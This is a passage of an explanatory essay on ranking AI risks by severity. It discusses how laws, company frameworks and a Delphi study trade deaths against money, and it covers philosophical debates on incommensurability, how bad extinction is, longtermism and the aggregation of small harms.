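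A comment from one anonymous panellist shows the effect of the "or" between deaths and money. This expert expected biased AI systems to cause at least 100 deaths over five years, even with mitigation, and thought it would be a struggle to keep the financial damage below $20 billion a year. If the yearly losses are counted together, $20 billion a year comes to $100 billion over the five years, and discrimination reaches the catastrophic level on money alone, although 100 deaths is ten thousand times too few to reach it.

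Another exchange rate comes in when the researchers average the levels into a score, because the step from severe to catastrophic then counts for no more than the step from negligible to minor. Take two invented risks. One is certain to do minor harm, which means injuries but no deaths, and it scores 2. The other has a 10% chance of killing over a million people and will otherwise do negligible harm:

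0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.4

The injuries rank higher, and the chance of a million deaths would have to reach 25% to tie with them. The levels also stop at 5, so a million deaths score the same as the death of everyone. The panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe are easier to interpret than these scores, although they still mix money, deaths and democracy.

### What do laws and companies count as a catastrophe?

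Legislators have had to draw similar lines. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Dividing the money threshold by the number of people gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. In July 2025 the bill's threshold was still 100 people, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), which would have made the figure $10 million.

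New York's legislators made the same change. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the state's law, with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) changes the first figure to more than fifty people and keeps the $1 billion. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendment also brought some key definitions into line with California's. The new threshold doubles the implied dollar value of each person, apparently to make the two states' laws consistent.

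The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means 3,000 people and $300 billion, equating the two thresholds gives $100 million per person killed or gravely injured, but the wording would also fit anything from about $20 million to $500 million. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, had the same dollar threshold but said only "many individuals" for the number of people, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

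OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that this document and its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework's higher threshold may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

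Some American agencies deliberately set a rate for converting deaths into money. The US Department of Transportation, which has to decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost, values a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. This figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, comes mainly from studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $132 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying at work, together they receive $13.2 million for one expected death. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and doesn't mean that any worker has agreed to die for $13.2 million.

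| Source of the rate | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic level | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| US Department of Transportation, value of a statistical life | 1 expected death | $13.2 million | $13.2 million |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
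| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

Except for the Department of Transportation's figure, these comparisons don't have to mean that the two sides are equally bad. A head teacher who phones parents when a child has a high fever or misses two lessons has two separate reasons to phone, and needn't think they are equally serious. Similarly, SB 53's threshold only determines which risks a developer must plan for. Nobody adds the dollars to the deaths, so the legislators didn't need to decide what a life is worth.

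That defence works less well for the Delphi study, because its levels determine a ranking. A $100 billion loss and a million deaths both score 5, so they count equally in the ranking, even though Saeri and colleagues may not have meant to equate a death with $100,000.

The spread in the last column is also large enough to reverse a ranking, even for people who agree on the facts. In an invented example, AI-assisted fraud costs $500 billion and kills nobody, while an AI-assisted pathogen kills 200,000 people. At $100,000 per death, the pathogen's harm equals $20 billion, and the fraud is 25 times worse. At $13.2 million per death, the pathogen's harm equals $2.64 trillion, more than five times that of the fraud.

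The order changes when a death is valued at $2.5 million. Every rate in the table except the Delphi study's is well above that, and few American officials, if any, would defend a rate of $100,000. So people can disagree about the right rate by a factor of five or more and still agree that the pathogen is worse.

Lost rights are harder to place. Neither state's law has a threshold for damage to democracy. An AI system could help somebody steal an election without meeting the definition of catastrophic risk, provided that nobody was badly hurt and no property was lost. New York's legislators also left out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which may be exactly what someone who fears concentrated power worries about. OpenAI lists election interference as a risk, under "harmful manipulation". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of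 control, but writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Ranking risks by deaths and dollars alone still assigns a weight to damage to democracy, because leaving it out counts it as zero.

### Might there be no correct rate?

Some philosophers think that no correct exchange rate exists between certain harms. They call two values incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. Such values can sometimes still be compared. A broken finger is less bad than the end of democracy, even without a common unit. Comparison is harder when the harms are closer in severity.

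Imagine a group uses AI to corrupt a country's election system so thoroughly that the country can't hold a trustworthy vote for twenty years, but no one dies. In a different disaster, a pathogen kills 50,000 people in the same country but leaves its politics intact. Suppose you think hard about both and can't say that either is worse.

Perhaps they are equally bad. But then a slightly milder pathogen, which kills 49,900 people, would have to be less bad than the lost elections. If s stands for severity:

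If s(lost elections) = s(50,000 deaths), and s(49,900 deaths) < s(50,000 deaths), then s(49,900 deaths) < s(lost elections).

Saving a hundred lives matters a great deal, but it probably wouldn't settle which disaster is worse. If you still can't say, the two weren't equal to begin with. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

Ruth Chang concludes in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can compare in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equal", which she calls being "on a par". Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to beat the other, and making one very slightly more creative wouldn't change that.

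Chang also argues that things on a par can still be compared. She imagines a hopeless artist, plainly less creative than Mozart, improving by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that any one small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. By the same reasoning, ten million deaths from the pathogen are clearly worse than the lost elections, and reducing the toll by one death at a time should never make the two disasters impossible to compare.

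You could accept that people get stuck on such cases and still reject parity. Maybe there is an exact answer they don't know, such as that the lost elections are as bad as 31,402 deaths. But it's hard to see what would make that number correct and 31,403 wrong. The philosopher John Broome more plausibly argues that "worse than" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and pulling out one hair doesn't settle the matter. Likewise, there may be a range of death tolls for which it is indeterminate whether the lost elections are worse.

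It matters little for ranking AI risks whether Chang or Broome is right. A scale that gives every harm a single number ranks every pair of harms as equal or one as worse, including pairs that may have no correct order.

### People make these trades anyway

Many economists would object that people constantly trade lives against money and freedom. Governments allow fast driving, although lower speed limits would save lives. In 2020 many governments postponed elections to slow the spread of Covid-19. Many people have risked death for the right to vote. If everyone makes such trades, it seems better to state the rate openly and apply it consistently.

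They are right about openness, because an official who refuses to put a value on a death still has to approve some safety measures and reject others. To use invented figures, she could easily spend $50 million to prevent one death on the railways and turn down a road scheme that would prevent one for $1 million. With a stated rate, somebody would notice the difference, and the same budget could save many more people.

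But people can choose an option without thinking it better. Someone with two very different job offers, neither of which seems better, will eventually take one. Choices also don't reveal a precise exchange rate between harms. If a government postpones an election by three months to save an expected 5,000 lives, we learn that it considers the delay less bad than 5,000 deaths, but not whether it considers the delay as bad as 4,000 deaths or as bad as four.

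Economists can try to find the rate more directly by measuring willingness to pay, as the Department of Transportation does through wages. But willingness to pay depends on wealth. Suppose one person earns $10,000 a year and would pay $20 to remove a small risk of death, while another earns $1 million and would pay $2,000 to remove the same risk. Taken literally, these figures imply that the rich person's life is worth a hundred times as much. The Department of Transportation avoids this conclusion by using one value for everyone in the country. That seems right, but it is a moral decision that wage data can't settle. Analysts who compare countries often let the value rise with national income, which would make an AI-assisted pandemic look much less severe if it spread mainly in poor countries.

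Valuing lives by age causes similar trouble. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an approach that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after groups representing older people protested. They objected to counting older people's deaths for less, not to an error in the data.

Health researchers have a measure that avoids money, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY):

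DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × the condition's weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If errors by medical AI leave 100 people with a condition weighted at 0.2 for 40 years, the harm is 100 × 0.2 × 40 = 800 DALYs. This equals the harm from 20 deaths of people who each had 40 years left. DALYs therefore allow a comparison between injuries and deaths that the Delphi scale makes only roughly.

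The result depends on the weight, though, which depends on whom researchers ask. People who live with a disability often rate their lives much higher than healthy people expect. If a year with a disability counts for less than a year without one, saving a disabled person's life also counts as doing less good than saving someone else's. Many people find that unacceptable, but they don't all agree on how to change the measure.

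None of this helps much with the stolen election, which makes nobody ill and so adds no DALYs. If researchers asked citizens to put a price on free elections, the answer would depend heavily on how they asked, because people generally demand far more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. Some people would also refuse to name any price for their vote, and they aren't obviously wrong to refuse.

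### Rankings with gaps

If some harms have no exact exchange rate, some pairs of harms can't be ranked. One way to represent this is to give a harm a range instead of a single number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lost elections are as bad as somewhere between 1,000 and one million deaths, and that nothing narrows this range. They are then worse than 100 deaths and less bad than five million. But they can't be ranked against 50,000 deaths, or against 49,900, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument.

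Better evidence about probabilities can sometimes settle which of two risks is greater, even when neither outcome is worse than the other. If the election disaster has a 30% chance of happening, its expected harm is equivalent to between 300 and 300,000 deaths. If the pathogen that would kill 50,000 people has a 0.1% chance, its expected harm is 50 deaths. The risk to elections then has the greater expected harm at every point in its range.

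Probabilities can't settle the ranking when they are close together. In the Delphi study, weapons and power centralisation differ by only three percentage points, and the harms involved are as different as mass death and permanent dictatorship. If any two risks in that ranking can't be ordered, it may well be these two. Other pairs are easy to rank. A million deaths are worse than a leak of a thousand people's data at any exchange rate that anyone would defend, and a dictatorship that kills a million people is worse than an otherwise identical one that kills nobody.

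## How much worse is extinction than a disaster that people survive?

A disaster that kills everyone is worse than one that kills nearly everyone, however we weigh different harms against each other. It is much harder to say how much worse, and extinction's place in a ranking of AI risks can depend on the answer. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

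Parfit's argument depends on what happens after the war, because the deaths alone don't support it. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the 99% war would kill about 8.12 billion people, and the 100% war would kill only 82 million more. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, human history can continue. Parfit compared that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

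Estimates of how bad extinction would be vary enormously. Rendall, who writes on population ethics, quotes one estimate that a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99% of people. He also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion, or less than $100,000 for each person then alive. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of $13.2 million per death. At that rate, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost about 180 times as much as Posner's figure, without counting anyone in the future.

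### Do most people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public a version of Parfit's question. They replaced the 99% war with a catastrophe that kills 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The table shows the share who chose the last two, as Parfit would have.

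| Wording | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

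Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues think one important reason is that people focus on the victims. They expected participants to find it easier to think about the end of the species in the zebra version, because they would feel less for individual zebras, and in the sterility version, because nobody dies. Both versions had the expected effect in Britain, but the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

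The reminder was that humanity could have a long future even after a disaster that kills many people, but not after extinction. In both countries, it more than doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often neglect the long-term consequences and might agree with him more if they reflected. But half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still disagreed after reading the reminder, so neglect can't fully explain the disagreement. Telling participants that the future would be wonderful is different because it gives them new facts to judge, and it makes sense to think extinction worse if it destroys something better.

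The last column covers only a few dozen people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related groups. These people had already chosen existential risk as their most important cause, so their agreement with Parfit is unsurprising. It suggests that people who work to prevent extinction disagree with the public about values as well as probabilities.

None of this shows how many times worse people think extinction is. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction within about a century bad, and 7% to 9% called it good. But when Americans ranked eight social problems, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness,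 and law and order.

The median American gave extinction a 5% chance this century and said it would need a 30% chance to become society's top priority. The Chinese figures were 15% and 40%. But these thresholds are an unstable measure of how bad people think extinction is. In one experiment, Americans who first considered a risk to a city of one million people lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't give preventing it any more priority over other problems. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't carefully measure how much participants preferred helping people who are alive now.

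### The argument from future lives

Longtermists, who think that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do, have developed Parfit's idea into an argument. Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) are well-known versions. The argument needs roughly five premises:

- it is bad if good lives never begin, and the more such lives are lost, the worse it is;
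- a future life counts as much as a present one;
- future lives would on the whole be good;
- if humanity avoids extinction, there will be an enormous number of them;
- a disaster that people survive leaves most of this future intact.

If all five are true, extinction is vastly worse than any disaster followed by a recovery. All five are open to dispute.

Many philosophers deny that it is bad when good lives never begin. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we should want to make people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible because 8.2 billion people die, but the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. The public seems undecided. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better when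 a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

Person-affecting views, which count only harm to particular people, have awkward consequences. Parfit points out that major policies affect which people will exist. If a government uses up natural resources now, different couples will meet and have different children than under a thriftier policy. The people alive in 200 years may be poor, but they can't say the thriftier policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it. On a person-affecting view, it is then hard to say what the government did wrong.

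Another problem is how to count miserable lives. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create a child who will live only in agony. But if miserable lives count against the future and happy lives count for nothing, almost any future is worse than none, because somebody in it will be miserable. Parfit examines a more moderate theory, on which extra happiness stops adding value above a certain limit in any period, while extra suffering is always bad. He imagines a population in which nearly everyone flourishes and one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. If the population is large enough, the theory implies that it would be better if nobody existed. Yet if the same people lived in different centuries instead, ten billion at a time, it implies that their existence would be very good. Parfit couldn't believe this, but he admitted he had not found a theory that solved all the problems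 about future people, so giving future lives little or no weight is not an obvious mistake.

#### Discounting and the quality of the future

Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. Even a small discount makes a large difference over centuries. Suppose 100 million people are born every year forever. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all those lives together count for as much as 10 billion present lives, and at 0.1% they count for as much as 100 billion.

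Discounting future money makes sense because people may be richer later, and so does allowing for the chance that humanity won't be around. Discounting lives just because they are in the future is harder to defend. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would be as bad as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Some philosophers reply that people are allowed to care more about those close to them, as parents do about their children. That could justify giving our own generation some priority, but it doesn't explain why a person born in 3000 should count for less than one born in 2900, since both are strangers to us.

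The future might also be bad. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and people who reject that view can still worry about future wars, oppression or the treatment of animals. In Schubert and colleagues' first survey, the average American expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Respondents who were more optimistic about the future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

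It is also unclear how bad human extinction caused by AI would be, because the AI systems might survive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions the view that a future without humanity might not be catastrophic if our successors are wiser and more numerous than we are. If AI systems that replaced people had good lives of their own, human extinction would not leave the future without good lives. But nobody knows whether such systems could have good lives, and their existence wouldn't make the deaths of 8.2 billion people any less terrible.

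### How many people would live?

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the future, in a 2013 article, has one billion people living on Earth for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. He concludes that lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this reduction only looks small. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's total. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long would require an extinction risk below about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. People today may be able to reduce the risk over the next few decades, but they have little control over what happens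 in a million years.

A second correction is to allow for the other dangers humanity will face. If L people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at r per century, the expected number of future lives is:

L × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = L × (1 − r) ÷ r

If each century has 10 billion people and a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number of future people is only 40 billion, because humanity probably wouldn't last more than a few centuries. With a 1% risk, it is about one trillion. Thorstad concludes that people who think humanity faces many grave dangers have less reason to think the future is astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass. Ord thinks humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk could fall to a very low level, but Thorstad doubts this.

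Thorstad's remaining objection concerns birth rates. Countries don't keep growing until they have as many people as they can feed, yet longtermists usually estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average worldwide, and far fewer in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that the average will settle at 1.66. On that assumption, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

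That projection is very speculative because it assumes that birth rates will stay low for centuries. If the average rose slightly above two children per woman and stayed there, the total could be many times larger. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on an online forum, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a future would add 10⁴³ lives to the expected number, far more than anything in Thorstad's calculation. His corrections therefore don't prove that the expected future population is small, but they do show that calling it astronomical relies on scenarios far outside past experience, such as settling other star systems or keeping the risk close to zero for millions of years.

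### Would the survivors rebuild?

Parfit's comparison depends on the 99% war leaving most of the future intact. It does if the survivors' descendants eventually fill the world again. But if couples have the same average number of children regardless of population size, a disaster that kills half the population also halves every later generation.

This reverses Parfit's result. The 99% war would destroy 99% of both present and future lives, and extinction would destroy the remaining 1%. The difference between peace and the 99% war would then be 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction, however long the future might be.

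*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard population models to challenge the idea that preventing extinction must be the top priority for people who care equally about all generations. According to Thorstad, Alexandrie and Eden find that wars and famines in the coming decades might prevent between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

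After a terrible war, survivors might have more children because land and housing are cheap, or fewer because farming and medicine have collapsed. Evidence from past plagues and wars could help show which is more likely, but nobody has seen the world's population recover from a 99% loss.

### Reasons that don't depend on a headcount

People who reject the argument from future lives can still think extinction is among the worst things that could happen. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns assumes that an act is wrong only if somebody could reasonably object to a principle that allows it. People who never exist can't object, so she argues that causing extinction would be wrong because living people would die early, suffer physically or live in dread of what was coming. These reasons are very strong, but they apply almost as strongly to a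 disaster that kills 99% of people.

Samuel Scheffler describes another loss, which the living would suffer even if nobody died early. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die, and then to imagine a world in which everyone has become infertile. Scheffler thinks people in either situation would lose much of their interest in projects such as curing cancer or reforming society, because the point of so many of our activities depends on people living after us. This gives even a selfish person a reason to care about humanity's survival. The argument applies most clearly to an extinction that people see coming, since a sudden one would leave them no time to lose interest in their projects.

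Parfit also mentions people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Many members of the public seem to value human progress too. Participants in one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys endorsed the loss of all human progress as one of the strongest reasons extinction would be bad, along with a duty to future generations and the pain of those who die.

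On this view, a civilisation that recovers from the 99% war could still write its greatest music, while extinction would end music forever. Parfit could therefore be right about which difference is greater even if only 25 billion more people will ever live. But the view doesn't provide a number to use in a ranking, because nobody has a convincing way to weigh undiscovered mathematics against deaths.

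### Extinction against weapons

The value of future lives can decide whether extinction or a weapon built with AI's help is the greater risk. Let p(E) be the probability of extinction, N the 8.2 billion people alive, and F the future lives that extinction would prevent, as far as a person counts them. Let p(W) be the probability of a weapons disaster and D the number of deaths it would cause. Extinction ranks first when:

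p(E) × (N + F) > p(W) × D

Suppose the weapon has a 20% chance of killing 400 million people (both figures are invented). Its expected harm is then 80 million deaths. For p(E), we can use the final estimates of the two groups that spent eight weeks debating AI risk, which were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants.

| Future lives counted (F) | Why someone might choose this figure | Extinction at 0.12% | Extinction at 20% |
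|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only present people count | 9.8 million | 1.6 billion |
| 25 billion | Birth rates stay low | 40 million | 6.6 billion |
| 40 billion | 10 billion people a century, 20% risk each century | 58 million | 9.6 billion |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion people a century, 1% risk each century | 1.2 billion | 202 billion |

The concerned group's estimate puts extinction far ahead of the weapon's 80 million in every row. People who accept that estimate can rank extinction first without caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes. They also say democratic governments can't rely on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

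With the sceptics' estimate, weapons come first unless F is above about 58.5 billion:

80 million ÷ 0.0012 − 8.2 billion ≈ 58.5 billion

The low-birth-rate projection and a future with a 20% risk every century both fall short of this threshold. But a sceptic who thinks AI is unlikely to destroy humanity may well think the same about other dangers, and so expect a long future. If she puts the total risk at 1% a century and the population at 10 billion, she should count a trillion future lives and rank extinction first, even though she thinks it unlikely.

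Two people with the same values can therefore rank these risks differently. If a sceptic and a concerned participant both count only people alive today, the sceptic puts weapons first and the concerned participant puts extinction first. Two sceptics who give full weight to every future life can also disagree if one expects birth rates to stay low and the other doesn't. People with different values can also agree. A sceptic who counts a trillion future lives and a concerned participant who counts none both put extinction first, with expected harms of 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion respectively.

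The formula assumes that the weapon costs no future lives, which is reasonable only if the population recovers. If later generations shrink in proportion to the deaths instead, the weapon also destroys a share of the future equal to D ÷ N, about 4.9%. Both sides of the comparison then grow by the same factor:

p(E) × N × (1 + F/N) > p(W) × D × (1 + F/N)

The factor cancels out, so F no longer affects the ranking. Extinction ranks first if its probability is above about 0.98%, whether a person counts a trillion future lives or none. A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive today would then agree on the order, provided they agreed on the probabilities.

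The borrowed estimates also cover more than extinction. The two groups forecast existential catastrophe, which included a collapse lasting at least a million years that some people survive. The probability of extinction alone can't be higher than their estimates and is probably lower. If it is half the sceptics' figure, F has to exceed 125 billion to put extinction first. The concerned group's ranking is much more robust. Even if extinction made up only a twentieth of their 20%, that 1% would be just enough to put it ahead of the weapon without counting any future lives.

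### A weapon that kills everyone

A weapon might cause extinction, so the two categories can overlap. The groups were asked about existential catastrophes caused by AI, and some participants may have had an engineered virus in mind. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that three-quarters of the sceptics' 0.12% comes from weapons and a quarter from loss of control. If F is a trillion, the expected harm from loss of control is about 300 million lives. The expected harm from weapons is nearly a billion, of which about 900 million comes from the small chance that a weapon kills everyone.

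Extinction is then the worst risk in a ranking by outcome, while weapons are the worst in a ranking by cause. A person who values future lives highly should care most about the cause most likely to end humanity, which may not be loss of control. Calling extinction a greater danger than weapons doesn't establish which kind of AI disaster to prevent first, because it compares an outcome with a cause.

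### Can anything be worse than extinction?

Some people think a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead, that is, to live under communist rule or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored what a nuclear war would do to future generations. If a tyranny fell after 200 years, later generations would be free, but extinction would prevent them from existing.

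AI could weaken this reply if it helped rulers watch everyone and made them less dependent on soldiers who might refuse orders. A dictatorship might then last as long as humanity does. If only well-being matters, permanent tyranny is worse than extinction only if the average life under it is worse than no life at all. Most people in past dictatorships probably had lives worth living. A tyranny that made future lives half as good would be half as bad as extinction on this measure. People who value freedom for its own sake could still rank the tyranny as worse.

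There is a stronger case that a future of vast suffering could be worse than extinction. Parfit compares two imaginary hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million suffer equally badly for fifty years minus a day. He thinks the second is plainly worse, and that the badness of suffering has no upper limit. If he is right, a future with enough misery could be worse than an empty one. Some researchers treat the risk of such a future as a priority in its own right.

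In the formula, this means F can be negative. Someone who expects future lives to contain more misery than happiness would subtract them from the harm of extinction. If the expected misery outweighed 8.2 billion deaths, extinction would count as an improvement. The few people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys who called extinction good may have believed something like this. But even someone that pessimistic has reason to fear losing control of AI, because the systems that took over could make the future even worse.

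## Can many everyday harms outweigh a small chance of catastrophe?

Everyday harms from AI, such as fraud or a leaked address, are minor next to a deadly pandemic, but they affect far more people. Anyone who ranks them against a catastrophe has to decide whether small harms to different people add up. Knowing how much worse one kind of harm is than another doesn't settle this. Someone could think dying is 100,000 times as bad for a person as having their address leaked, and still deny that 100,001 leaked addresses are worse than a death.

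### Jones and the World Cup

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is getting extremely painful shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts that most people would agree.

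In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding up small harms to weigh them against a large one. He argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by how good or bad the results are, must accept that enough mild headaches are worse than one innocent person's death.

He reaches this conclusion in small steps. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but billions of headaches are worse than one sprain. Many sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilations, enough of which are worse than one death. "Worse than" also seems to be transitive: if a broken leg is worse than a sprain and a sprain is worse than a headache, a broken leg is worse than a headache. It follows that enough headaches are worse than a death. Similar steps lead from a death to leaked addresses, through lost homes, drained bank accounts and afternoons wasted on the phone to a bank.

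One way to resist this argument is to deny one of its steps. In *Headaches, Lives and Value*, Dorsey (2009) argues from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life. Norcross thinks this kind of view has a consequence that is hard to accept. If death is worse than any number of lesser harms, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

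Denying transitivity is no easier. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can choose among three tracks. On the first, the trolley kills one person; on the second, it breaks a million people's legs; on the third, it gives ten billion people headaches. If the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the broken legs are worse than the death, then every track is worse than some other track and the driver has no best choice.

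Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. The steps between harms do need to be large enough for the sequence to reach headaches eventually. If the harms had scores of 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, each would be milder than the last, but the sequence would never reach a headache with a score of 0.1. But for familiar harms such as sprains and broken legs, it is hard to say where the scores would level off.

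Norcross also points out that it can be right to raise a speed limit, even though this kills a few people and makes life only a little more convenient for many. Carlson finds the analogy dubious. One difference is that most drivers both enjoy the convenience and run the risk, whereas Jones suffers all the pain and doesn't get to watch the football.

### Adding up all harms, none, or some

The three main views differ on whether many everyday AI harms can outweigh mass death. The figures in this example are invented. An AI-assisted pathogen kills 20,000 people. A faulty AI system wrongly refuses disability benefits to 200,000 people, many of whom lose their homes, and each refusal is a quarter as bad as a death. Another system exposes trivial personal details of five billion people, and each exposure is one hundred-thousandth as bad as a death. The refusals add up to the equivalent of 50,000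 deaths, and so do the exposures.

| View | Benefit refusals against 20,000 deaths | Privacy losses against 20,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Refusals are worse | Privacy losses are worse |
| No aggregation | Deaths are worse | Deaths are worse |
| Limited aggregation | Refusals are worse | Deaths are worse |

**Full aggregation** adds up all harms, so enough trivial privacy losses can outrank 20,000 deaths. Its defenders can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers as large as five billion. But the result also depends on how bad a privacy loss is compared with a death, which nobody can estimate well. If a privacy loss were one millionth as bad as a death instead of one hundred-thousandth, the total would fall to the equivalent of 5,000 deaths, and the privacy losses would rank below the 20,000 deaths.

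Someone who rejects aggregation entirely compares only individuals, so no one's loss of privacy or benefits can outweigh another person's death. But then the number of deaths doesn't matter either, because a pathogen that kills 20 million people harms no individual more than one that kills 20,000. Scanlon tried to avoid this by letting additional people break ties, so that if one death balances another, a third person's death decides the matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, reports that critics remain unpersuaded. Without a solution of this kind, the view is of little use for ranking AI risks.

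Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep what is attractive in both views. The philosopher Frances Kamm argued that when rescuers can save only one of two people, the fact that saving one would also cure a bystander's sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the observation that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Under his principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", smaller harms count together against a greater one only if each is serious enough in comparison.

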